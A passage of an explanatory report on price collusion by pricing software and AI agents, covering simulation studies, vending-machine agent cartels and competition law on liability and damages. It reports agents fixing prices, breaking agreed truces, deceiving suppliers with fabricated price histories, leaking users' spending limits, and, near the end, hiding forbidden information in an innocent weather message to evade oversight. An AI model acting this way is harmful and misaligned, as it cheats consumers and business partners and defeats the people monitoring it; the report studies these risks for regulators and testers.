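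Profits came close to the monopoly level with the first instructions. With the second, the average price was 1.69, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92, and the index was about 0.55. Adding an instruction to prefer earlier profits to later ones should have weakened the threat of retaliation, but the average price stayed the same.

Agents with the first instructions wrote more often in their notes about avoiding price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose again. The agent set prices higher by about 5% of the difference between the monopoly price and cost. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by a similar amount. These effects are small, so the notes about price wars explain only part of the overcharge.

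When the researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first instructions, the index was about 0.43, well below GPT-4's near-monopoly result. The average price was still 22% above the competitive one. They also report that Claude and Gemini models set prices above the competitive level, to varying degrees.

*Sticky Collusion* (2026) used a newer model, GPT-6-Luna, in five markets of this type. It counted a market as collusive once both prices had twice been within a range around the monopoly price, from about $1.70 to $2.32. Three markets met this test, after 13, 21 and 23 rounds. In the other two, prices stayed above the monopoly level.

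The experimenters then continued each of the three collusive markets for ten more rounds in three ways: with both original agents, with one replaced, and with both replaced. Prices remained in the band in all 30 rounds when both agents stayed, but in only 9 when one was replaced and 1 when both were. The replacements didn't help buyers, because the new agents opened with even higher prices, near the maximum that any customer would pay according to their instructions.

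This complicates the earlier results, because Fish and colleagues also gave their agents a maximum price. Some of the overcharge in such experiments may come from agents starting too high and lowering prices slowly, without any threat of retaliation. The buyer overpays in either case, but the cause matters for remedies, because wiping an agent's memory could end collusion and still leave prices high.

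### Cartels among simulated vending machines

The agents in those duopoly experiments could only see each other's prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, each model runs its own vending machine at the same location and tries to make as much money as it can. The models can also message each other, so they can agree explicitly to fix prices, as in an ordinary cartel.

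Several AI agents have colluded to raise prices. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, but less than earlier models. But in June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models in the Arena to propose collusion. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 sent about six times as many messages to other agents, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, because a larger share of its messages was about coordination.

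The agents easily agreed on prices by talking, but the agreements didn't last. Reece (2026), a blogger summarising TechCrunch's account of a July test, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that three competitors who paid $1.50 for a drink should all charge at least $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 price truces in these tests, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. Opus 5 also noted that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors anyway.

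Customers may gain little when a cartel breaks down this way. Someone who buys from Sol saves one cent, and prices become competitive only if the other sellers keep undercutting Sol.

The most recent results are more encouraging. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of the three models colluded in September. There were only four Arena games, so this could be luck. The models also deceived their suppliers, so the lack of collusion doesn't show that they had become more honest. Opus 5.5, for example, calculated fake price histories to use in negotiations.

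### Would this happen in real shops?

The main reason to doubt that pricing programs would collude in practice used to be that they learned slowly. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds to stabilise at typical settings, or about eight years for a shop that changes its price every five minutes. The researchers replied that prices began to rise much earlier and that a company could train its program in a simulation first. When they paired trained programs with unfamiliar rivals, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original time. Language models weaken the objection further, because they start with general knowledge and don't need this training. GPT-6-Luna reached collusive prices within 23 rounds, or about three weeks for a shop that reprices once a day.

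The number of sellers is a better reason for doubt. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, the index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Collusion among language models seems to weaken faster. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), agents that valued future profits highly kept prices 36% above the competitive level when there were three of them, 11% above it with four and 3% with five. A dishwasher with a competitive price of $480 would then cost about $653, $533 or $494. Dozens of shops may sell a popular dishwasher, but three or four sellers is realistic for a spare part, a flight between two smaller cities or petrol in a small town.

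Using different software can also prevent collusion. The same study paired a language model with a Q-learning program and found no lasting collusion in 1,000 rounds, because the Q-learning program couldn't interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate. Smaller differences may not prevent it. When Fish and colleagues gave the two sellers different instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price, although the seller with the second set of instructions earned more. They also warn that competing shops could have identical instructions if they use the same ready-made pricing assistant.

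All of these markets are artificial. Costs stay fixed, the same sellers usually compete throughout, and each sees the other's price immediately. In one of Calvano and colleagues' variations, a seller entered and left the market at random, and the index fell below 0.60. The vending simulations also have no competition authority watching and no manager reading the messages.

The German study partly answers this objection because it used real prices, but petrol suits collusion unusually well. The product is nearly the same everywhere, drivers have few stations to choose from, and each station can easily check its rivals' prices. Dishwashers differ in size, noise and features, and each model competes with many others. The evidence therefore supports concern about markets with few sellers and visible prices. It gives much less reason to expect collusion to add 17% to the price of a dishwasher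 that many shops sell, raising it from $480 to $560.

### Four ways for agents to coordinate

In most of these experiments, a formula or simulated customers did the buying. Adding buying agents creates new possibilities, which differ in who gains and how much evidence supports them.

| Who coordinates | What researchers or companies have shown | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Selling agents, against buyers | Collusion in simulations, and higher petrol margins with older software | Collusion against buying agents in a real market |
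| One supplier that serves both sides | Companies already supply agents to both sides | The supplier uses its position to raise prices |
| A buying agent and a selling agent, against the consumer | Agents reveal their users' limits and deceive business partners | The two make a side deal |
| Buying agents, against sellers | Two bidding agents kept prices down in simulated auctions | Consumers' agents do this in shops |

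*Sticky Collusion* comes closest to testing the first case with agents on both sides. In a second experiment, five language models bought from five others, and the sellers could chat among themselves while a simulated chief executive pressed them for higher margins. But each seller had only one lot to sell per hour and each buyer wanted only one, so a seller gained nothing by undercutting the others. Real shops can usually sell more by charging less, so the experiment can't show whether buying agents would force prices back down.

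The second case needs no agreement between agents. If one company runs both the consumer's agent and the shop's, its systems may hold both her $600 limit and the shop's $500 minimum. The company could keep the two sets of data apart or steer the price in favor of whichever side pays it more. OpenAI already offers products to both sides, though nobody has shown that it uses them this way. In Anthropic's trading trials, Claude models represented both buyers and sellers but still competed, and the stronger model got better prices for its own side. However, the participants were Anthropic's own employees, so the trials are weak evidence of how a supplier that earns a commission on every sale would behave.

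A side deal would be worse for the consumer, because her own agent would be working against her. Suppose the selling agent offers to send more business to her agent's provider if her agent accepts $590 and tells her that no discount was available. There's no published example of a shopping agent doing this. An agent that carelessly reveals its user's limit also costs her money, but it isn't making a deal, because it gets nothing in return. The models in Andon Labs' tests deceived suppliers to benefit the business they were running, not to betray it. For now, a provider that accepts commissions is a more likely cause of disloyalty than a secret bargain between two agents.

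The fourth case could benefit consumers. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid against each other for the same item 300 times, without exchanging messages. The item was worth the same to both, the highest bid won, and the winner paid what it had bid. In a competitive auction, both should bid close to the full value, which leaves almost no profit. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments often bid well below the full value, and their average profit was 11.5% of it, compared with 0.6% for agents told that higher bids win more often. As with selling agents, one sentence in the instructions accounted for most of the difference.

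This result could apply to second-hand goods or event tickets that buyers bid for. It applies less directly to a shop with 200 dishwashers in stock, where one customer's purchase doesn't prevent another's. To put pressure on that shop, buying agents would have to refuse a $560 price together, and there is no evidence yet that consumers' agents do this. It might also be illegal, since agreements among buyers can break competition law, just as agreements among sellers can.

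### Could buying agents make collusion harder?

Gal and Elkin-Koren (2017) argued in *Algorithmic Consumers* that software acting for buyers could disrupt collusion among sellers. They expected such software to choose products, negotiate, complete purchases and even form coalitions of buyers automatically. In a later ProMarket article, Gal recommended such software as a market remedy while the law adapts, along with nudges by online platforms. For example, a marketplace could display a seller more prominently if it cuts its price.

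Buyers' agents probably can't prevent collusion just by comparing prices, even though this helps a shop that undercuts its rivals win more customers. Calvano and colleagues tested a market with identical products, where all the buyers go to the cheapest seller, and the index still exceeded 0.77. When buyers compare prices perfectly, a shop gains more from cutting its price but also loses more if its rivals retaliate. Today's agents don't compare prices that well anyway. In Microsoft's simulated market, they usually accepted the first offer they received, which gives a shop little reason to undercut its rivals.

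Buying agents could do more by changing how they buy, for example by pooling orders. In the earlier example, a price cut gained a shop 30 in the first week and then cost it 80. Suppose a provider collected its users' dishwasher orders and invited shops to compete for them once a month. A shop that cut its price would gain about four weeks' worth at once, or 120, and two weeks of retaliation would cost it nothing because no orders would arrive in that time. Its rivals could retaliate at the next monthly order, but a more distant loss is a weaker deterrent. However, users would have to wait for their dishwashers, which is acceptable for a planned kitchen but not for someone whose machine has just broken.

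Private negotiation could also make collusion harder. The pricing programs in the simulations had access to every price their rivals charged, and Calvano and colleagues note that sellers on Amazon can look up current and past prices automatically. If a selling agent gives a buying agent a discount in a private conversation, rival shops can't see it and so can't retaliate. This advantage would disappear if rival shops used a common supplier that could see all the discounts.

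Finally, buyers' agents could search beyond the usual shops. Collusion among language models nearly vanished when the number of sellers rose from three to five, and collusion among the Q-learning programs weakened when one seller came and went. An agent that regularly checks small or new shops could give them enough sales to stay in the market. But it would have to look past the first page of results, and in one test even the best agent never did so when the marketplace steered it.

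No experiment has yet tested these strategies against selling agents that have learned to collude. The strategies also depend on providers wanting lower prices. A provider that charges a flat subscription can attract customers by finding them cheaper dishwashers, but one that takes a percentage of each sale earns less when prices fall.

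## Who is liable for a price that agents fixed?

If the shops' agents raised the price of a dishwasher from $480 to $560 only by watching each other's public prices, probably nobody is liable. Competition law forbids sellers to agree on a price, but not to arrive at the same price separately. Whether the buyer can recover her $80 therefore depends on facts she can't see, such as whether the agents exchanged messages or the shops gave confidential data to the same supplier.

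### Why the law requires an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts require some form of agreement for all three. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between businesses that restrict competition, and also "concerted practices". In 1972, the EU's Court of Justice described these as coordination in which businesses knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without reaching a full agreement. The concept is somewhat broader than a US conspiracy, but it still requires direct or indirect contact between rivals. UK law is nearly the same as EU law on this point.

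When two shops keep a dishwasher at $560 only because each expects the other to respond to a price cut with its own, buyers are as badly off as they would be under a cartel, but it's hard to say what a court should order. A court can order cartel members to stop meeting and making promises, but it can't sensibly order a shop to ignore its rival's price. To order lower prices, it would have to work out the right price itself. Tacit collusion is therefore lawful, and section 1 and Article 101 don't treat it differently when software sets the prices.

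A buyer who claims that sellers fixed a price must prove more than that their prices were similar. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment* (2026), a case about hotel prices, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit explained that the buyer also needs "plus factors", such as a motive to fix prices, conduct that would make no sense in a competitive market, or signs of a traditional conspiracy. When there are only a few sellers, motive and odd conduct may prove little, because a seller that fears retaliation from rivals also keeps its price high. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1993 that parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. Parallel prices set by pricing programs usually have another explanation, since each program could have learned by itself that cutting prices lowers profits.

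### When software carries out an agreement

David Topkins, who had sold posters through Amazon's marketplace, agreed in 2015 to plead guilty to price fixing in the US and pay a $20,000 fine. He and other sellers had agreed on prices for certain posters, and he wrote code that made his company's software follow the agreement. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) describes a similar UK case from 2016, in which two poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to keep to the deal. Both cases were legally simple because people had made the agreements.

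In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether travel agencies could be liable for a discount cap imposed through shared booking software. Eturas ran a booking system that Lithuanian travel agencies used on their websites. Its administrator sent the agencies a message through the system announcing a 3% cap on online discounts, then changed the software to apply the cap. An agency could still offer a bigger discount, but only by taking extra technical steps. The Court held that if an agency knew about the message, a national court could presume it had joined a concerted practice, but sending the message didn't by itself prove that the agency had read it. An agency could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that it had publicly objected, reported the matter to the authorities or regularly given bigger discounts.

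A selling agent could read such a message and apply the cap before any employee saw it. European authorities would probably still hold the shop responsible, since EU law already makes a business liable when its employees join a cartel without their managers' knowledge. In the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), four UK regulators take the view that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce the responsibility of the business using it. US law is less certain, because courts look for a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", and software may not be conscious. The objective standards that Ayres and Balkin propose would avoid this problem by judging what the agent did.

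If real shops' agents agreed on a minimum price in writing, as some of Andon Labs' vending agents did, the logs would contain an offer and an acceptance, which is better evidence than cartel investigators usually find. An offer that nobody accepts isn't an agreement under section 1 of the Sherman Act, but the FTC can challenge it as an unfair method of competition.

### When rivals use the same pricing program

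In hub-and-spoke collusion, competitors coordinate through a common intermediary, such as a software supplier. The supplier is the hub, the competitors are the spokes, and US courts call the agreement among the competitors the rim. Without that agreement, the competitors only have separate contracts with the same supplier.

The Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, decided in August 2025, concerned separate contracts of this kind. Hotels on the Las Vegas Strip licensed the same pricing software from Cendyn at different times over about a decade. Guests who had paid high room rates sued, but on appeal they dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another and argued instead that the licences together had raised prices. The court disagreed, comparing the software to market research that several hotels might buy. If they all learn that guests like to sleep late, each may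 start charging for a late checkout, but each still has the same reason to compete. The court noted that its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information among them. It also left open whether a business restrains trade by giving someone else binding control of its prices.

A year later, the Third Circuit allowed a similar case against Cendyn and the operators of Atlantic City casino-hotels to proceed. These guests alleged that the software combined each hotel's confidential prices and occupancy with its rivals', and that the hotels accepted its recommendations 90% of the time. They also alleged that hotels needed special permission to override a price, and that Cendyn scored them on how often they did so. In 2022, the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25% more for them. That is odd for a casino-hotel, which loses a potential gambler with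 every empty room. The court only had to decide whether the guests' account was plausible, so its ruling doesn't establish that any of this was price fixing.

In *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) say the most meaningful difference between the two cases is the allegation that rivals pooled confidential data. They think the rulings may conflict enough to interest the Supreme Court, which declined to hear *Gibson* in April 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that claims can survive if plaintiffs allege that rivals pooled sensitive data, and will fail otherwise.

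The Third Circuit quoted a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the FTC. Under that test, if it isn't acceptable for "a guy named Bob" to collect every seller's confidential pricing strategy and then tell them all what to charge, it probably isn't acceptable for an algorithm either. The court distinguished such an arrangement from petrol stations that put the same formula into their own spreadsheets.

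### What RealPage had to change

RealPage supplies software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government sued it in August 2024, alleging that it used landlords' confidential data to align rents. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), RealPage must stop using other landlords' confidential data when its software generates a price. It may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from current leases. It also can't discourage landlords from overriding its recommendations, and any feature that accepts prices automatically must let each landlord set the limits.

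RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, and *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (Real Estate News, 2025) reports that it faced no financial penalty. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). Tenants did better in a separate Tennessee lawsuit, where a group of landlords agreed in 2025 to pay more than $141 million.

If a supplier of selling agents accepted the same terms, its agents could learn from shops' year-old sales data but couldn't see a rival's current stock or private discounts. That would protect the secret discounts that make collusion harder. Agents could still collude tacitly through public prices alone, as the language models in Fish and colleagues' experiments did. Most online shops publish their prices, so a ban on pooling confidential data protects someone buying a dishwasher less than someone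 renting a flat.

### California's law and the European investigations

California's *AB 325* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method used by two or more persons that uses competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. The data can be public, so two shops whose agents run the same program and check rivals' websites could be using such an algorithm.

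Using such a program is unlawful only when it is part of a conspiracy, which was already illegal, or when someone who uses or distributes it coerces another person to adopt its recommendations. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) notes that coercion requires no agreement. It adds that the law doesn't define coercion, but legislative materials suggest the term covers penalties for refusing a recommended price. A supplier that cut off shops for selling a dishwasher below $560 could be liable even if the shops had agreed on nothing.

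AB 325 also makes it easier to sue. A complaint only has to make a conspiracy plausible; it doesn't need facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. According to Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026), it's unclear whether federal courts will apply this rule. The buyer would still have to prove the conspiracy later.

In Europe, the CMA is investigating whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared sensitive information through STR, a hotel data tool owned by CoStar. Knights' *CMA investigation into hotel data sharing* says the current phase is expected to last until January 2027. Paul, Weiss' *Enforcement on Algorithmic Pricing Starts to Bite in Europe* (2026) reports that the European Commission is conducting several confidential investigations into algorithmic pricing.

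### Who would owe the $80?

The answer depends on how the sellers reached $560.

| How the price rose | Is it unlawful? | Who could be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Each shop's agent reacts to the others' public prices | Probably not | Nobody |
| The agents exchange messages and agree on $560 | Yes, if the court attributes the messages to the shops | The shops |
| The shops give one supplier confidential data and follow its prices | Probably, if each knows that the others do the same | The shops and the supplier |
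| The shops separately license the same agent, which pools no confidential data | Probably not, unless someone coerces them in California | Whoever coerces them |

One company may also supply both the buyer's agent and the shop's. If the company uses her $600 limit to help the shop charge more, it has misused her information, but no competitors have agreed on anything. Her claim would rest on consumer law, data protection or the company's duties to her. If the company also runs agents for several rival shops and combines their secrets, it becomes a hub linking those competitors.

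If an agent buying a dishwasher for someone makes a side deal with the selling agent, the buyer loses money through her agent's disloyalty, much as if a human agent had taken a bribe. The deal isn't a cartel, and she wouldn't have to prove anything about the wider market for dishwashers. Calling it price fixing would make her case harder, because one overpriced purchase rarely harms competition as a whole.

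### Could the buyer be liable for what her own agent agreed?

Buyers can also form illegal cartels, for instance by agreeing never to pay more than $480 for a dishwasher. But a consumer using a shopping app is very unlikely to be liable if her agent joined one. Article 101 applies to businesses, and someone buying a dishwasher for her own kitchen isn't one. AB 325 expressly excludes end consumers. Section 1 has no such exclusion, but a court would need evidence that she had joined the scheme, and she probably wouldn't know it existed. Terms that make her "responsible" for her agent's transactions wouldn't show that she had joined. A landlord who used the same app to equip 50 flats would have less protection, because he buys for a business.

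The provider is a more likely defendant. It writes the agents' instructions, can see thousands of users' spending limits, and has enough money to be worth suing. Suppose ten of its users want the same second-hand dishwasher at an auction, and it tells nine of their agents not to bid. The seller loses the benefit of competition among them, and only the provider knows why. In the EU, a company can be liable for organising a cartel even if it doesn't trade in the market concerned. The US has a similar rule for a hub that organises an agreement among competitors.

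The seller would still have to show that the ten users agreed with one another, which is doubtful if none of them knew about the others. A provider's decision about how its own agents bid may count as one company's choice. The risk of liability is greater if two providers agree on a maximum price, or if the users are businesses that know they are pooling their limits. In an Illinois case, for example, hospitals and doctors accuse health insurers of using a shared tool from MultiPlan to keep payments low. A judge let the claims proceed in 2025.

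Openly pooling orders is safer. A provider that tells shops it has 500 customers and invites bids is negotiating as a large buyer, which is usually lawful unless it controls so much of the demand that sellers have no one else to sell to.

### How would the buyer get her money back?

If a cartel did raise the price, US federal law entitles the buyer to three times her $80 loss, or $240, plus her legal costs. To win, she has to prove the agreement and show what the dishwasher would have cost without it. Economists usually estimate this from prices before and after the cartel, or in places it didn't reach. Their reports can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so suing only makes sense as a group. If 50,000 buyers each lost $80, their losses total $4 million, and they could recover $12 million after tripling.

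Buying agents could make group claims harder. One calculation covers every shopper if they all pay the same $560, but if their agents negotiate prices from $530 to $590, the shops will argue that some buyers lost nothing and that the court should examine each purchase separately. To counter this, an economist could use good logs to show that the cartel had raised the starting point for every negotiation.

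Since *Illinois Brick* (1977), federal law has generally allowed only direct purchasers to claim damages, so the buyer must also have bought from a company that took part in the price fixing. She qualifies if the shops fixed the price and one of them sold her the dishwasher. If the manufacturers fixed the wholesale price instead, the shop is the direct purchaser. Many states, including California, let indirect purchasers claim under state law. Using an agent that orders in her name shouldn't affect her right to claim, but a provider that bought the dishwasher and resold it to her might become the direct purchaser.

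Contract terms can also block group claims. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), the Supreme Court enforced a ban on group claims even though proving an individual case would have cost more than the claimant could win. A state attorney general can avoid this problem by suing on behalf of residents. Private group claims remain possible where no such term applies. Law360's *Consumers Win Partial Class Cert. In Amazon Antitrust Suit* reports that a Seattle judge partly approved a class of online shoppers who say Amazon's pricing policies made them pay more on Walmart's and eBay's marketplaces.

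EU law lets indirect purchasers claim and presumes that cartels cause harm, but the buyer still has to prove how much she lost. She gets her $80 loss plus interest, but not triple damages. Bringing thousands of buyers together is difficult in practice because the EU's directive on group actions for consumers doesn't cover competition claims, and national procedures vary. The UK allows a representative to sue for everyone affected unless they opt out.

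All of this assumes that somebody discovers the cartel. The CMA offers up to £250,000 to people who report one, and leniency to businesses that confess. Both depend on a person knowing about the cartel, and when agents collude by themselves, there may be nobody who does. The CMA is also screening markets for algorithmic collusion, which seems more likely to work in such cases.

### Should liability still depend on an agreement?

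The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should ban pricing algorithms that support prices above the competitive level, even if nobody has agreed on anything. He argues that courts focus on communication between people because they can't observe a manager's strategy. An investigator could inspect and test a program's strategy, for example by checking whether it retaliates against price cuts, much as Calvano and colleagues did.

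Ordinary price matching can look like retaliation. Suppose two shops charge $560 and one cuts its price to $520. If the other matches it, buyers save $40, as they should under competition. But if every shop knows that the others will match immediately, none gains much by cutting first. A more careful test is whether a shop's program gives up profit to punish a rival. If its most profitable reply that week was $525 but it charged $480 and then returned to $560, that looks like punishment. Even this test would miss agents that start with prices too high and lower them slowly, as some did in *Sticky Collusion*.

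A rule that presumed collusion whenever a shop's agent reacted to rivals would be too broad, because a cautious shop might then ignore the cut to $520 and stay at $560. An earlier draft of AB 325 was too broad in a different way. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have banned using a common pricing algorithm if the user knew, or should have known, that someone else would use it for similar products. Two petrol stations could have broken that law just by using the same popular program.

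A narrower presumption is easier to defend. If rivals knowingly give a supplier confidential data and nearly always follow its prices, the law could require them to prove that they set their prices independently. The rivals have access to the software and contracts, while the buyer has only a receipt. Honest shops could avoid the presumption by keeping their data separate.

Testing could help where there is no shared data. The CMA already advises businesses that use language models for pricing to stress-test their prompts and to consider explicit instructions against collusion. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, one sentence in the prompt made a large difference to prices, so even simple tests might catch some problems. Testers should measure prices as well as read the agents' messages, because agents can conceal what they share. The CMA cites an experiment in which agents told not to share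 information learned to hide it in an innocent-looking message about the weather. Testers should also repeat the test when the model changes.

A bad result in a simulation is weak evidence of what happened in a real shop, so it would be better grounds for ordering changes than for awarding damages. In the UK, the CMA can already impose remedies after a market investigation without proving an agreement. Germany's competition authority has had a comparable power since 2023, which could matter for its petrol stations. Neither procedure would refund the $80, but either could lower future dishwasher prices while still allowing shops to look at their rivals' websites.
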